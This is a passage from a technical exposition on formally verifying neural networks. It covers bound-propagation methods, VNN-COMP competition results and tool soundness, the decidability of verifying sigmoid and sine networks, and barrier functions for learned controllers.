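Interval arithmetic bounds ReLU(x) by [0, 1] and −x by [−1, 1], so the enclosure is [−0.5, 2.5]. It contains zero, so the proof fails. No input reaches the lower end, because that would require both ReLU(x) = 0, which holds only for x ≤ 0, and −x = −1, which holds only for x = 1. Splitting the box at zero is not enough, because the enclosure on [0, 1] is still [−0.5, 1.5]. The pieces of [0, 1] must be narrower than 0.5 for their lower ends to be positive.

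**Linear relaxation.** Instead of an interval, a linear relaxation bounds each neuron by two straight lines. If a neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for any slope a from 0 to 1.

In the example, f(x) ≥ 0.5 − (1 − a)x. The line's lowest value on [−1, 1] is a − 0.5. With a = 0 the bound is −0.5, the same as with intervals, and with a = 1 it is 0.5, which is exact. Any a above 0.5 proves the property. Because x stays in the formula as a symbol until the end, the x inside the ReLU can cancel the x on the skip connection.

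CROWN, a method from 2018, does this for whole networks by working backwards from the score. It writes the score as a linear function of the last hidden layer, then replaces each neuron with one of its lines (the lower line if its coefficient is positive, the upper line if it is negative). This gives a linear function of the layer before, and CROWN repeats the step for each earlier layer until it has a single linear function of the input, whose minimum on a box is easy to compute. The bounds l and u come from running the same procedure on the earlier layers. If the range between them does not contain zero, the neuron is stable (always on or always off) and needs no relaxation.

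CROWN uses a fixed rule that sets a slope to 1 if the range reaches further above zero than below it, and to 0 if it reaches further below. This rule can give a loose bound. On [−1.1, 1], it sets a = 0 and gives a lower bound of −0.5, although f never falls below 0.5. α-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. In this example the bound is a − 0.5, so the ascent moves a up to 1. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the proof remains sound whenever the program stops the ascent.

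Several tools use zonotopes, which describe each neuron as a centre plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. Neurons share these unknowns, which also lets terms cancel. But the standard zonotope bounds the ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l), here 1/2. This gives a lower bound of exactly 0 for f, which doesn't prove that f is positive.

**Splitting a neuron.** If the neuron is on, the score is 0.5 + x − x = 0.5. If it is off, the score is 0.5 − x with x ≤ 0, which is at least 0.5. Both cases are positive, which proves the property. This is branch and bound again, but it splits on a neuron's state instead of cutting the input box. With only ReLU neurons the search must end, because once every neuron has a fixed state nothing remains to relax. (For smooth activations there are no such states, and the program has to cut a neuron's range at chosen points.)

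The condition x ≤ 0 is easy to lose. If a program replaces ReLU(x) by 0 and then minimises 0.5 − x over the whole box, it gets −0.5 at x = 1, an input that does not belong to this case. With one input it could shrink the box to [−1, 0]. But for a neuron deep in a network, the inputs that switch it off form a region with slanted sides. β-CROWN puts the condition into the bound itself. For any β ≥ 0, the product βx is at most zero on this branch, so

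0.5 − x ≥ 0.5 − x + βx.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the full box is 0.5 − |1 − β|, which is 0.5 at β = 1. As with the slopes, every permitted β gives a valid bound, and gradient ascent searches for the best one. These steps require little enough computation that a graphics processor can handle many branches at once.

**Mixed-integer programming.** A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the example, let y stand for ReLU(x) and let s be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The constraints

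y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ s, y ≤ x + 1 − s

then force y = ReLU(x), and the solver minimises 0.5 + y − x. Solvers usually begin by letting s take any value between 0 and 1. In this case that already gives 0.5, because y ≥ x. The relaxation is tighter than a single line because it keeps both lower constraints, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, at once. In larger networks the solver also has to branch on s, and each step costs more than a CROWN bound. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above, turns to mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks.

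**SMT solvers.** SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine true-or-false reasoning with another kind, here arithmetic. NeuralSAT does this by looking for an input with f(x) ≤ 0 and treating "the neuron is on" as a true-or-false variable. If the neuron is on, the score is 0.5, which contradicts f(x) ≤ 0, so the solver records that the neuron must be off. If it is off, the score is at least 0.5, so the solver records that it must be on. The two records contradict each other, so no such input exists. In a larger network, the solver might record that neurons 3 and 17 cannot both be on, which rules out a quarter of all on/off patterns at once.

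### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs these tools on shared benchmarks, using equally expensive rented hardware and a time limit for each instance. Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 instances in the main track of 16 benchmarks, NeuralSAT 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092. In 2026 there were 13 tools, and the main track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances and a combined time limit of 132 hours. α,β-CROWN came first again, settling 3,164 instances (94%), followed by Vibecheck with 3,108 (92%), PyRAT with 2,679 (79%) and NeuralSAT with 2,637 (78%). The benchmarks differ between the years, so the higher totals don't measure progress.

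ACAS Xu accounts for 186 of the 2026 instances. Four properties are checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each, with 116 seconds allowed per instance. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. In about a quarter of the instances, the score is therefore zero or negative somewhere in the box.

Two simpler entries show what individual techniques contribute. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, without any splitting. Agate combines interval propagation with splitting the input box. Together, the tools settled every instance in the four benchmarks below, so the number of true properties is known.

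| Benchmark | Inputs | True properties | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by Agate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 54 | 85 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifier) | 30 | 418 | 161 | 162 |
| Dist Shift (altered digit images) | 792 | 64 | 53 | 0 |
| MalBeWare (malware classifier) | about 4,000 | 121 | 120 | 0 |

With five inputs, crude bounds on many small boxes work better than good bounds on one large box, but splitting the box does not work when there are hundreds of inputs. The comparison between Agate and SuperSimple is rough because Agate was an early implementation and, unlike SuperSimple, ran on a graphics processor. Still, without splitting, SuperSimple's linear bounds left 85 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties unproved, while five other tools proved all 139 within the time limit.

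Larger networks are not always harder to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change. But it could neither prove nor disprove 22 of the 60 instances in a benchmark of much smaller image classifiers. The organisers had chosen the benchmark's instances partly because earlier runs of 1,000 seconds had failed on them.

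The way a network is written also affects verification, as it did for 2x − x. The ReluSplitter benchmark takes existing instances, some of them from ACAS Xu, and rewrites each network to compute the same function with fewer stable neurons. For example, replacing a value z with t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) leaves it unchanged but introduces two neurons that may switch. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 instances, but SuperSimple proved only 28 of the 96 true properties.

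No tool proved that any property held for the traffic-sign recognition networks. These networks use a sign function as their activation, so even their scores are discontinuous. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and the other nine remain unresolved.

### Wrong answers

In 2026, PyRAT and Vibecheck gave no wrong answers, α,β-CROWN and CORA gave 1 each, SobolBox 2, ACT 10, SuperSimple 14, nnenum 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. Many of these were claims of a violation without a valid counterexample, rather than false proofs. Agate's author attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that wrote them out.

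On most benchmarks, a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample, so some results are hard to interpret. On a benchmark of 200 properties of small vision transformers (image classifiers built on attention), ACT reported proofs of all 200, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, proved 123. ACT received the full score because nobody produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had removed the instances for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. On a benchmark of larger image classifiers, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's 200 reported proofs therefore need independent confirmation.

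Two benchmarks are designed to address this problem. SoundnessBench contains networks with hidden counterexamples that the usual gradient search tends to miss. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT gave eight of its wrong answers there. The other, SAT ReLU, encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas in much the same way as the reduction above, so the right answers are known in advance. Four tools got all 100 right, while SuperSimple made 14 errors and CORA made one.

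SobolBox is unsound by design. It samples the network, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports a property as proved if the resulting range contains no violation. In 2025 it gave 55 wrong answers, or 437 if violations within a tolerance of one millionth are included. Kaulen and colleagues added the tolerance because the same counterexample could give slightly different outputs on different hardware. This rounding problem also affects sound methods.

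Vibecheck's clean record is striking because its developers produced it in about two months by having the AI model Claude write the code. It passed the two benchmarks designed to catch errors, while several tools with years of published research behind them did not. Passing them does not prove that the program is sound. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

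### When intervals are enough, and when they cannot be

Interval propagation requires much less computation than the other methods, so it would be useful to train networks on which it works well. Two theorems about whether such networks exist appear to contradict each other.

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, prove that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded set and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a network N such that, for every box B in the set, interval propagation through N gives lower and upper bounds within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on B. Earlier work had shown this for ReLU, and they extend it to "squashable" activations. These either never decrease and level off at both ends, as sigmoid and tanh do, or can be combined into a function that does. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is 0 up to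 x = −1, then rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there.

The proof builds the network explicitly. A steep enough activation is almost a step, the difference of two steps is a bump over one cell of a grid, and a careful sum of bumps approximates f. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid with ten cells per side has 100,000 cells for five inputs, but 10^784 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Wang and colleagues also show that no efficient construction exists, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. If there were one, a single interval pass through the new network would give the range of f. But approximating the range of a network with outputs between 0 and 1 is itself a hard problem for any tolerance below 1/2. (With a tolerance of 1/2, one can always answer "1/2".)

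Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove an impossibility result with just three points on a line. Put the points at −2, 0 and 2, and require a negative score around −2 and 2 and a positive score around 0. The regions extend up to the midpoints, −1 and 1. A simple network does this:

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|.

The function g is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. On [−r, r], interval propagation gives the bounds [1 − 2r, 1], so it can prove that g is positive only when r is below 0.5, even though g is positive on the whole interval for every r below 1. Mirman and colleagues show that for any ReLU network, whatever its shape, there is an interval inside one of the three regions where the output has the required sign but interval propagation cannot prove it.

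The theorems are compatible because Mirman and colleagues require one network to work for all intervals near the boundary between classes, while Wang and colleagues allow a different network for each δ. If f is at least m on some box, the network of Wang and colleagues has an interval lower bound of at least m − δ there, which proves the sign if m is greater than δ. But the score is zero at x = 1, where it changes sign, so the margin shrinks to zero on intervals closer and closer to that point. For any fixed δ, some of these intervals have a margin smaller than δ. A smaller δ helps with those but requires a different network, which fails on intervals still closer to the boundary.

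If the regions stop short of the midpoints, at a radius α below 1 around each point, the construction of Wang and colleagues works again, but it needs more than one hidden layer. For every such α, Mirman and colleagues describe a set of points that no network with one hidden layer can classify in a way that can be proved with intervals. The number of points in the set is at most proportional to 1/α. One hidden layer is enough to classify them correctly, so the extra depth is needed only for the proof.

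Mirman and colleagues offer their results as an explanation for a gap in image classification. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best networks of the time classified over 95% of test images correctly, but the best certified robust accuracy was about 60%. The three-point theorem does not explain this gap on its own, because it relies on intervals that come arbitrarily close to the boundary, whereas certified accuracy uses a fixed radius. The theorem about a fixed radius covers only networks with one hidden layer, and these networks are deeper. The difficulty of constructing a network that can be analysed with intervals seems a more likely obstacle.

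The impossibility result also does not extend to linear relaxations. Both neurons in g have negative coefficients, so the relaxation uses their upper lines, which on [−r, r] are (x + r)/2 and (r − x)/2. These add up to r, so the lower bound is 1 − r, which is exact. For r = 0.8, the relaxation proves that g is at least 0.2, while interval propagation gives a lower bound of only −0.6. The same calculation is exact on every interval inside the three regions, so a linear relaxation proves for this two-neuron network everything that interval propagation cannot prove for any ReLU network.

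## Sigmoid, tanh and sine networks: where exact decision procedures run out

The complete methods for ACAS Xu always finish because each ReLU has only two states, both linear. Sigmoid, tanh and sine are curved, so they can't be split into finitely many linear cases. Nobody knows whether an algorithm could answer every exact question about a deep sigmoid network. On a bounded box, however, this difficulty is limited to scores whose lowest value is exactly zero.

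### Non-polynomial activations, polynomial constraints

Moshe Leshno and co-authors proved in 1993 that networks with one hidden layer and a continuous activation can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded set if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. If the activation is a polynomial of degree d, the network's output is a polynomial of degree at most d, however many neurons the layer has. With d = 2, for example, the output always differs from |x| by at least 1/8 somewhere on [−1, 1].

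The other half of the theorem is easiest to see for a smooth activation s. If s is not a polynomial, there is a point b at which none of its derivatives is zero. Two neurons and a constant then produce something close to a square:

(s(b + hx) − 2s(b) + s(b − hx)) / h² ≈ s″(b) · x² for small h.

Similar differences with more terms give x³, x⁴ and so on, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set.

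ReLU is non-polynomial in this sense, yet y = ReLU(x) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0.

A procedure that Alfred Tarski published in 1948 decides any statement about real numbers that consists of polynomial constraints with rational coefficients, joined by "and", "or" and "not", with "there is" and "for every" in front. If polynomial equations and inequalities of this kind can describe the graph of the activation, the procedure settles every question about the network that can be written in this form.

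Tarski's procedure removes the variables one at a time. For example, "there is an x with x² + px + q = 0" is equivalent to p² ≥ 4q, which doesn't contain x. Once all the variables are gone, only comparisons between rational numbers remain. The drawback is the running time. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), Tarski's own algorithm was non-elementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds its running time, and later algorithms reduced this to doubly exponential. At n = 10, 2^(2^n) already has 309 digits. ReLU networks don't need this procedure because their constraints are linear within each case.

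### One hidden layer of sigmoids

The substitution t = e^(2x) turned a two-neuron tanh network into a cubic. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) uses the same idea for a sigmoid network with one hidden layer and any number of inputs. Let d be a common denominator of the first-layer weights, and let tⱼ = e^(−xⱼ/d) for each input xⱼ. The exponential inside each sigmoid is then a product of integer powers of the tⱼ, times e^(−b), where b is that neuron's bias. Clearing the fractions leaves polynomial constraints, to which Tarski's procedure applies.

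The theorem of Ivanov and colleagues requires e^b to be rational for every bias b. The corresponding exponentials of the ends of the input box must also be rational. Since e^q is irrational for every nonzero rational q, any network with a nonzero bias stored as a finite string of digits fails this condition. They call the condition mild because a tiny change to the parameters satisfies it, but the exact answer then applies to the altered network rather than the original.

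The condition seems to be unnecessary. If the weights, biases and box ends are rational, then these constants are integer powers of a single number, θ = e^(1/D), for some positive integer D. Tarski's procedure can treat θ as one more variable and eliminate the others, leaving a finite list of polynomials in θ whose signs decide the question. Charles Hermite proved in 1873 that e is transcendental, so θ is too, and a polynomial with rational coefficients can be zero at θ only if all its coefficients are zero. We can therefore determine every sign by computing θ to enough digits. So for one hidden layer of sigmoid or tanh neurons, the question is decidable even when there is an exact tie with zero.

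### The exponential function problem

A second hidden layer puts exponentials inside exponentials, and no substitution removes both. The natural way to describe such networks is with polynomial constraints together with the function e^x. In the 1950s Tarski asked whether a decision procedure exists for this extended language too, and his question, known as the exponential function problem, is still open.

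In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) study networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations, where NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + ReLU(x)). They prove that an algorithm exists to decide every verification question about these networks if and only if one exists for Tarski's exponential function problem.

The direction from networks to formulas is the easy one. Their toy network has three inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

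y = 4 · sigmoid(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₃)).

Suppose the question is whether y can lie between 1 and 2. Write r for the input of the sigmoid and s for its output. Since sigmoid(r) = e^r/(1 + e^r), the sigmoid becomes the constraint

s · (1 + e^r) = e^r,

and everything else in the network is linear or a ReLU. (The ReLU formula that Isac and colleagues print has no solution when the neuron's input is exactly zero, because it uses "if and only if" where "if" is needed. The slip doesn't affect the theorem.) A procedure for Tarski's problem would then answer the question. Here the answer is yes, because three equal inputs give y = 2.

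In the other direction, someone supplies a formula with products and exponentials, and the task is to express it with a network. A network multiplies only by fixed weights, so it has no direct way to multiply two variables. Logarithms provide one. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is exactly ln x. For x between 0 and 1,

ln x = sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

At x = 0.5, this gives 0 − 1.0986 + 0.4055 = −0.6931. The inverses are available because a verification question may involve finding a number a with sigmoid(a) = x. Logarithms turn c = a · b into ln c = ln a + ln b for positive numbers (negative ones need a few extra cases), and y = e^x into x = ln y. For example, solving e^x = 3x reduces to a question about a single neuron, because the solutions are the zeros of NLReLU(3x − 1) − x for x ≥ 1/3, at about 0.619 and 1.512.

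A verifier only answers questions of the form "is there an input such that …", while statements in Tarski's problem may alternate "for every" and "there is". Isac and colleagues get round this with Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie's result that deciding "there is" statements about the function exp(1/(1 + x²)) is enough to solve Tarski's problem. The *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* give a shorter proof, but they also let a network's specification alternate quantifiers, so their version is less informative about ordinary verifiers.

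The equivalence also depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. Without it, the construction of the logarithm fails, and tanh doesn't help because it can be written in terms of sigmoid, as tanh(x) = 2 · sigmoid(2x) − 1. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, the theorem therefore gives only one direction of the equivalence. A procedure for Tarski's problem would decide verification for these networks, but verification might be decidable even if Tarski's problem is not. Isac and colleagues list removing NLReLU as future work.

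### What Schanuel's conjecture would settle

Macintyre and Wilkie showed in 1996 that Tarski's problem has a positive answer if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The equation e^x = cx shows why a conjecture about numbers matters to an algorithm. It has two solutions for c > e, none for 0 < c < e, and one for c = e, where the line touches the curve. Because e is irrational, a rational c never equals e, so a program that compares the two to more and more digits always stops.

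With one hidden layer, the transcendence of e was enough to rule out every accidental tie. Deeper networks lead to exponentials of exponentials. Mathematicians know very little about these, and nobody has even proved that e^e is irrational. Schanuel's conjecture, if true, would supply the missing facts. The conjecture is that if no sum of the numbers z₁, …, zₙ with rational coefficients is zero unless every coefficient is zero, then at least n of the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, e^z₁, …, e^zₙ are linked by no polynomial equation with rational coefficients. With z₁ = 1 and z₂ = e, it implies that no such equation links e and e^e, so e^e would be irrational.

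Ivanov and colleagues apply the result to networks. If the conjecture holds, exact verification of sigmoid networks of any depth is decidable. Most of the conjecture remains unproved, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) describes the hypotheses behind exact verification of smooth networks as contested.

### Finitely many sign regions, except with sine

Even without a decision procedure, we know that the zero set of a sigmoid network has finitely many connected pieces. Wilkie proved in the 1990s that the real numbers with the exponential function are o-minimal, which means that any set of real numbers described by a formula in this language is a finite collection of points and intervals. It follows that every describable set in several dimensions has finitely many connected pieces.

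A formula of this kind can describe any network with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations. The inputs with a positive score therefore form finitely many connected regions, as do those with a negative score and those with a score of zero, on the whole input space and not just on a box. The continuous function x · sin(1/x) changes sign infinitely often near zero, so no such network can equal it there.

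The number of regions also has a limit that depends only on the network's architecture, because the formula can treat the weights as variables too. The bound of 2^k − 1 zeros for k tanh neurons covered only networks with one input and one hidden layer, but o-minimality shows that deeper networks have a limit too. O-minimality doesn't show where the regions are, and by itself it doesn't give a value for the limit.

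Sine is different. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly at the whole numbers, one can write questions about whole numbers as questions about real ones. Let p be a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Then

p(x₁, …, xₙ)² + sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πxₙ) = 0

has a real solution exactly when p is zero at some whole numbers x₁, …, xₙ. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every p. Isac and colleagues cite a result of this kind for real arithmetic with the exponential function, sine and the constants ln 2 and π. The argument needs an unbounded domain, since a bounded one contains only finitely many whole numbers.

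There appears to be no published theorem on whether exact verification of sine networks themselves is decidable. The argument above doesn't transfer directly, because it evaluates p at arbitrarily large numbers, and a sine neuron outputs only values between −1 and 1. With one hidden layer and rational weights and biases, the problem is decidable, even for unbounded inputs. One can replace each input xⱼ with the pair cos(xⱼ/d) and sin(xⱼ/d), whose squares add up to 1. The addition formulas for sine then turn every neuron into a polynomial in these pairs, and the remaining constants all come from one transcendental number, as they did for sigmoid. On a bounded box, sine networks of any depth have finitely many sign regions.

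### On a bounded box, only exact ties are out of reach

A program can still verify most sigmoid and sine networks. Let F be a score on a bounded box, and let m be its lowest value there. Suppose the enclosure of F on a sub-box of width w is at most K · w wide, which holds for interval arithmetic with the usual activations. The program can run branch and bound on the box and also evaluate F at the centre of each piece with increasing precision.

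- If m > 0, every enclosure lies above zero once w is less than m/K, which proves that F is positive.
- If m < 0, some centre eventually has a score that is provably negative.
- If m = 0, the program runs forever.

The argument needs no conjecture and works for sine as well as for sigmoid. For a given network, exactly one value of the output bias makes m equal to zero, as with the tanh curve that touches zero without crossing it. So the open problems in logic matter here only when m is exactly zero. The running time can still be long, because a box with n sides of length 1 must be divided into about (K/m)^n equal pieces. With K = 10, m = 0.1 and five inputs, that is 10 billion pieces.

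In 2012, Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proposed relaxing the question so that the program always stops. In a delta-decision, the user chooses a tolerance δ > 0, and the program returns either "no solution" or "delta-satisfiable", which means that a solution exists once every constraint is loosened by δ. To look for an input with F(x) ≤ 0, the program cuts the box into pieces until the enclosure of F on each piece is either entirely positive or narrower than δ. If all the enclosures are positive, no solution exists. Otherwise, some enclosure is narrower than δ and contains a number that is zero or less, so every score in that piece is below δ. Gao and co-authors built the solver dReal on this principle.

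If a solver reports "no solution", the original constraints provably have none. "Delta-satisfiable" proves only that the score is at most δ somewhere, so the original constraints may still have no solution. For example, at a bias of 0.300284, the touching curve stays at least 0.0000009 below zero, but with δ = 0.000001 a solver may correctly report that "the curve reaches zero" is delta-satisfiable. A smaller δ helps unless there is an exact tie.

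Allowing a tolerance also puts the problem back in the same complexity class as ReLU verification. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that deciding whether a score can reach zero, up to an error of ε, is NP-complete for activations with a finite Lipschitz constant. Bournez and colleagues show in a preprint that this remains true even if no layer has more than six neurons. In their version, the answer must be "yes" if some output comes within δ of a target region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away, while either answer is acceptable in between.

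To check a "yes", a program evaluates the network at a proposed input to within δ/4. If each of T layers multiplies an error by at most L, computing each layer to within δ/(4T · L^T) is enough. For ten layers with L = 4 and δ = 0.01, this takes about 32 binary digits, and the number of digits grows only in proportion to the depth. We have no such limit for checking an exact tie, because we don't know how many digits it would take to distinguish a score from zero.

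To prove hardness, Bournez and colleagues take a ReLU network that encodes a hard problem and replace each ReLU with a few neurons that closely imitate it. Their theorem requires a non-polynomial activation, so the property that makes networks flexible in Leshno's theorem also makes them hard to verify. They say the theorem covers every analytic non-polynomial activation that a computer can evaluate efficiently, including sine, but not softmax or attention.

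### Networks that run for an unlimited number of steps

Even for ReLU networks, some questions become undecidable when the network is applied repeatedly. Bournez and colleagues repeatedly feed the output of a network with four inputs and four outputs back into it, and ask whether it ever enters a given region. If the limit on the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, the question is NP-complete. If the limit is a number written in binary, which can be exponentially large, the question is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. Without a limit, no algorithm can decide it, even though all the values stay between 0 and 1.

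The proof builds a network that simulates an arbitrary computer program, storing the program's memory, a string of 0s and 1s, as a single number. The main difficulty is that a ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot read the first digit of a binary number, which jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2. The encoding therefore uses base 4 and writes each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. Numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, so the network's output can rise gradually across the gap. Multiplying by 4 then brings the next digit forward.

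But a verification question covers a whole box of inputs, including numbers in the gaps between valid encodings. No continuous preprocessing can move them all to valid encodings, because the image of a box under a continuous function is connected and the valid encodings are isolated from one another. Bournez and colleagues therefore give the network a fourth value, which becomes positive as soon as the network reads an invalid digit and never returns to zero. The target region requires this value to be zero, which excludes false solutions.

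*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* proves a related result for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. No algorithm can decide, for every such network with ReLUs inside and a sigmoid at the end, whether there is a string of any length that gets an output of at least 1/2. Since sigmoid(z) ≥ 1/2 exactly when z ≥ 0, this is a question about the sign of the sigmoid's input. A spam filter that reads emails of unlimited length word by word is a network of this type.

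### Lines and polynomials in place of the activation

Practical tools replace the curved activation with something simpler and track the error. CROWN's linear relaxation, which bounds the activation between two lines, also works for sigmoid and tanh, provided one line lies below the curve and the other above it. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking a line at no more than four points proves that it stays on the correct side of the curve over a whole interval. The gap between a line of slope a and the curve is smallest either at an end of the interval or where the curve also has slope a, and an S-shaped curve has at most two such interior points.

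For example, the line 0.2z + c is a valid upper bound for sigmoid on [−2, 2] if c = 0.532. Where sigmoid has value s, its slope is s(1 − s), which equals 0.2 at z ≈ ±0.962. Sigmoid minus 0.2z is about 0.519, 0.469, 0.531 and 0.481 at −2, −0.962, 0.962 and 2, and 0.532 is above the largest of these.

Zhong and colleagues use the check in zero-knowledge proofs, which let the owner of a network prove a property without revealing the weights. For four-layer digit classifiers with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer and about 2.9 million parameters, each proof took about 330 seconds to produce with sigmoid or tanh and 226 seconds with ReLU. The proofs apply to a version of the network with rounded weights. The researchers tested the effect of this rounding on the original network but did not prove a bound on it.

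A **Taylor model** follows the curve more closely. It consists of a polynomial and an interval that contains the error, and each operation updates both. For z between 0 and π/2,

tanh(z) = z − z³/3 + R, where 0 ≤ R ≤ 2z⁵/15.

A proof about the polynomial carries over to the network only if the error is smaller than the margin. For the score 0.46 − tanh(x) on [0, 0.5], replacing tanh with the polynomial gives a minimum of about +0.0017, at x = 0.5, so the approximate score is positive everywhere. But the true score there is about −0.0021, so the network does change sign. The proof doesn't carry over because the error can be as large as 0.0042, which exceeds the margin of 0.0017. With 0.47 instead of 0.46, the approximate score's minimum is about 0.0117. Subtracting 0.0042 still leaves at least 0.0074, which proves that the true score is positive.

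Adding terms reduces the error only for |z| below π/2, where the Taylor series of tanh around zero converges. At z = 2, the polynomial above gives −0.67, while tanh(2) is 0.96. Covering a wider range requires several expansions around different points.

**Bernstein polynomials** avoid this limit because they use values of the function and no derivatives. For a score F on [0, 1], the polynomial of degree n is

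B(x) = Σ F(k/n) · C(n, k) · x^k · (1 − x)^(n−k), summed over k = 0, …, n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. This is the average of F(k/n) when k is the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x. The fraction k/n has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n) around x, so the error is at most L/(2√n), where L is the Lipschitz constant of F. If F has a second derivative of size at most M, the error is also at most M/(8n).

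The error bound requires only L, so F can be an entire network of any depth. But with five inputs between 0 and 1, L = 1 and a target error of 0.05, the same calculation gives degree 500 in each input, or about 3 × 10^13 evaluations. For the sign of a single score in one variable, using the value at the nearest sample would be better, because every x is within 1/(2n) of a sample and the error is at most L/(2n). The polynomial is useful when a later calculation requires a formula, for example when the network's output controls a physical system.

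Ivanov and colleagues instead translate a sigmoid network exactly. For a fixed x, let g(t) = sigmoid(tx). Then

g(0) = 1/2, g′(t) = x · g(t) · (1 − g(t)), and g(1) = sigmoid(x).

So one can compute a sigmoid by starting at 1/2 and following this differential equation for one unit of time. A layer of N neurons becomes N such equations, and moving to the next layer resets the clock and the starting values. The result is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete switches. Tools for such systems already existed. If the network controls a vehicle, the vehicle's equations of motion become part of the same system.

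The translation is exact, but the tool that analyses the resulting system introduces error. Ivanov and colleagues tried dReach, which gives delta-decisions but apparently could not handle more than a few dozen variables. They chose Flow*, which encloses the system's trajectories in Taylor models but is not guaranteed to reach an answer. At similar accuracy, mixed-integer programming was faster on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Flow*'s grew linearly.

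Ivanov and colleagues' main example is a simulated car whose engine is too weak to climb a hill directly, so it has to gain speed by first driving up the opposite slope. The controller has two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. The car starts at a position between −0.6 and −0.4, and the property to prove is that it reaches the top with a reward of at least 90 (large control inputs reduce the reward). They split the starting positions into 13 intervals and proved the property on 12 of them, in 8 to 24 minutes each. The proof failed for positions from −0.6 to −0.59, and a simulation from −0.6 ended with a reward of 88, so the property is false on that interval.

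## Learned stability and safety functions for controllers

The proof for the simulated car follows its trajectories from the start until they reach the top of the hill, so it covers a limited time. A drone that has to hover indefinitely needs a proof with no end time. Control theorists construct such a proof by assigning a number to every state of the system and proving which way that number changes. A network can compute the number, and the proof then consists of establishing the sign of a score throughout a region.

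### Why a continuous trajectory cannot become unsafe

The state of a system is a list of numbers, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. A controller reads the state x and chooses an input u, such as a force. Once the controller is fixed, the state follows an equation dx/dt = f(x), where f(x) is the rate of change of each number in the list. For example, take a system that drifts away from zero by itself, dx/dt = x + u, and a controller with a single neuron, u = −2 tanh(x). Together they give

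dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x).

The force never exceeds 2, so it overcomes the drift only near zero. The two balance at x ≈ ±1.915. From any state between these values, x goes to 0, and from any state outside them, |x| grows without limit.

A barrier function B is a differentiable function that is negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. It proves safety if, in addition, B decreases wherever it equals zero. By the chain rule, B changes along a trajectory at the rate ∇B(x) · f(x), where ∇B is the gradient of B, so the condition is

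∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 at every x with B(x) = 0.

Suppose a trajectory x(t) begins at a starting state and is unsafe at time T. Let b(t) = B(x(t)), which is continuous. It is negative at time 0 and positive at time T, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals zero at some time in between. Let s be the first such time. Since b is negative before s and zero at s, its slope at s cannot be negative. But that slope is ∇B · f at a state where B = 0, and the condition requires it to be negative there. By contradiction, no such trajectory exists.

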